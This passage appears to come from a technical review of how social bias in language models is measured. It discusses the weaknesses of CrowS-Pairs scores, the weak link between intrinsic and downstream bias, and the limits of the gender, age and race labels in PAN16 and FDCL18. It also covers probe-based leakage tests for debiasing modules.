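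CrowS-Pairs does not measure how much more likely a model rates one sentence of a pair than the other. A model that rates the stereotype far more likely in half the pairs and far less likely in the other half gets a perfect 50, as does a model that chooses at random. When a test has few pairs, changes in just a few of them can also shift the score a lot. On the religion test, the improvement from MAFIA's religion adapter in BERT is a net change of three pairs.

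More fundamentally, such scores may not predict bias in applications. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared bias scores for 19 language models with measures of bias in tasks built on them. The two did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched measures and noisy test data. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that this is unsurprising because stereotyped associations and unequal performance can be independent. For example, a hate-speech classifier might associate nurses with women and still be equally accurate for tweets by women and men.

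Some evidence is positive. Shen and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues in which debiasing a language model also reduced bias in later tasks. But they also cite Steed and colleagues, who found that bias in the task's own dataset explains more of the outcome than bias in the language model does.

Results from 2025 are also mixed. *Bias after Prompting* found that bias in the core model carries over into prompted answers, which suggests that measuring the core model is useful. But Open-DeBias did well on BBQ and barely changed the StereoSet score. A stereotype score is therefore a reason to test the application, but it can't replace that test.

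### What the labels leave out

Every leakage figure also depends on how someone chose to assign people to groups. BIOS and PAN16 have only female and male gender labels, so they can't show how a module affects non-binary people.

The PAN16 gender and age labels are partly inferred. According to Elazar and Goldberg, annotators looked up users' LinkedIn profiles and judged gender from names and photographs, discarding unclear cases. They took age from a published birth date or estimated it from the year the user began a degree.

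The dataset covers 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. In the modular experiments the oldest group has only about 2,000 tweets, which could come from as few as two people. The DAM and ModDiffy papers describe a random split into training and test data, and don't mention keeping each user's tweets together. A probe could therefore score well by recognising a familiar author's style, without learning anything general about age or gender. The same problem would complicate the missing ten-group test, since some of the ten groups may contain only one or two people.

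The race labels on FDCL18 are really dialect labels, so a Black author who writes in standard English may be labeled white. A module could reduce leakage to 50% on these labels without removing other clues to race, such as the names of places or churches.

### Leakage as a warning sign

Leakage is still worth measuring. Training a probe takes little compute and requires only vectors and group labels. Researchers don't have to decide first which errors matter most in an application. They can also use the results to compare different modules within a paper, though baselines vary too much for comparisons between papers.

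A probe can succeed on new texts only if z contains information about the label, but it can fail to find information that is there. Adding the age module to the gender module raised BERT-Mini's gender leakage, so there is good evidence that the modules interfere in that model, and the near-perfect results in BERT-Base are weaker evidence that they don't interfere there.

An operator who already has labels for both attributes can also train a probe on the combined groups and compare error rates across them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma suggest another check that doesn't require a better probe. The operator trains a classifier on texts from only one group, so that it can't learn to use the difference between groups, and then applies the debiasing. If the classifier starts to depend on the attribute, the debiasing has introduced that dependence.
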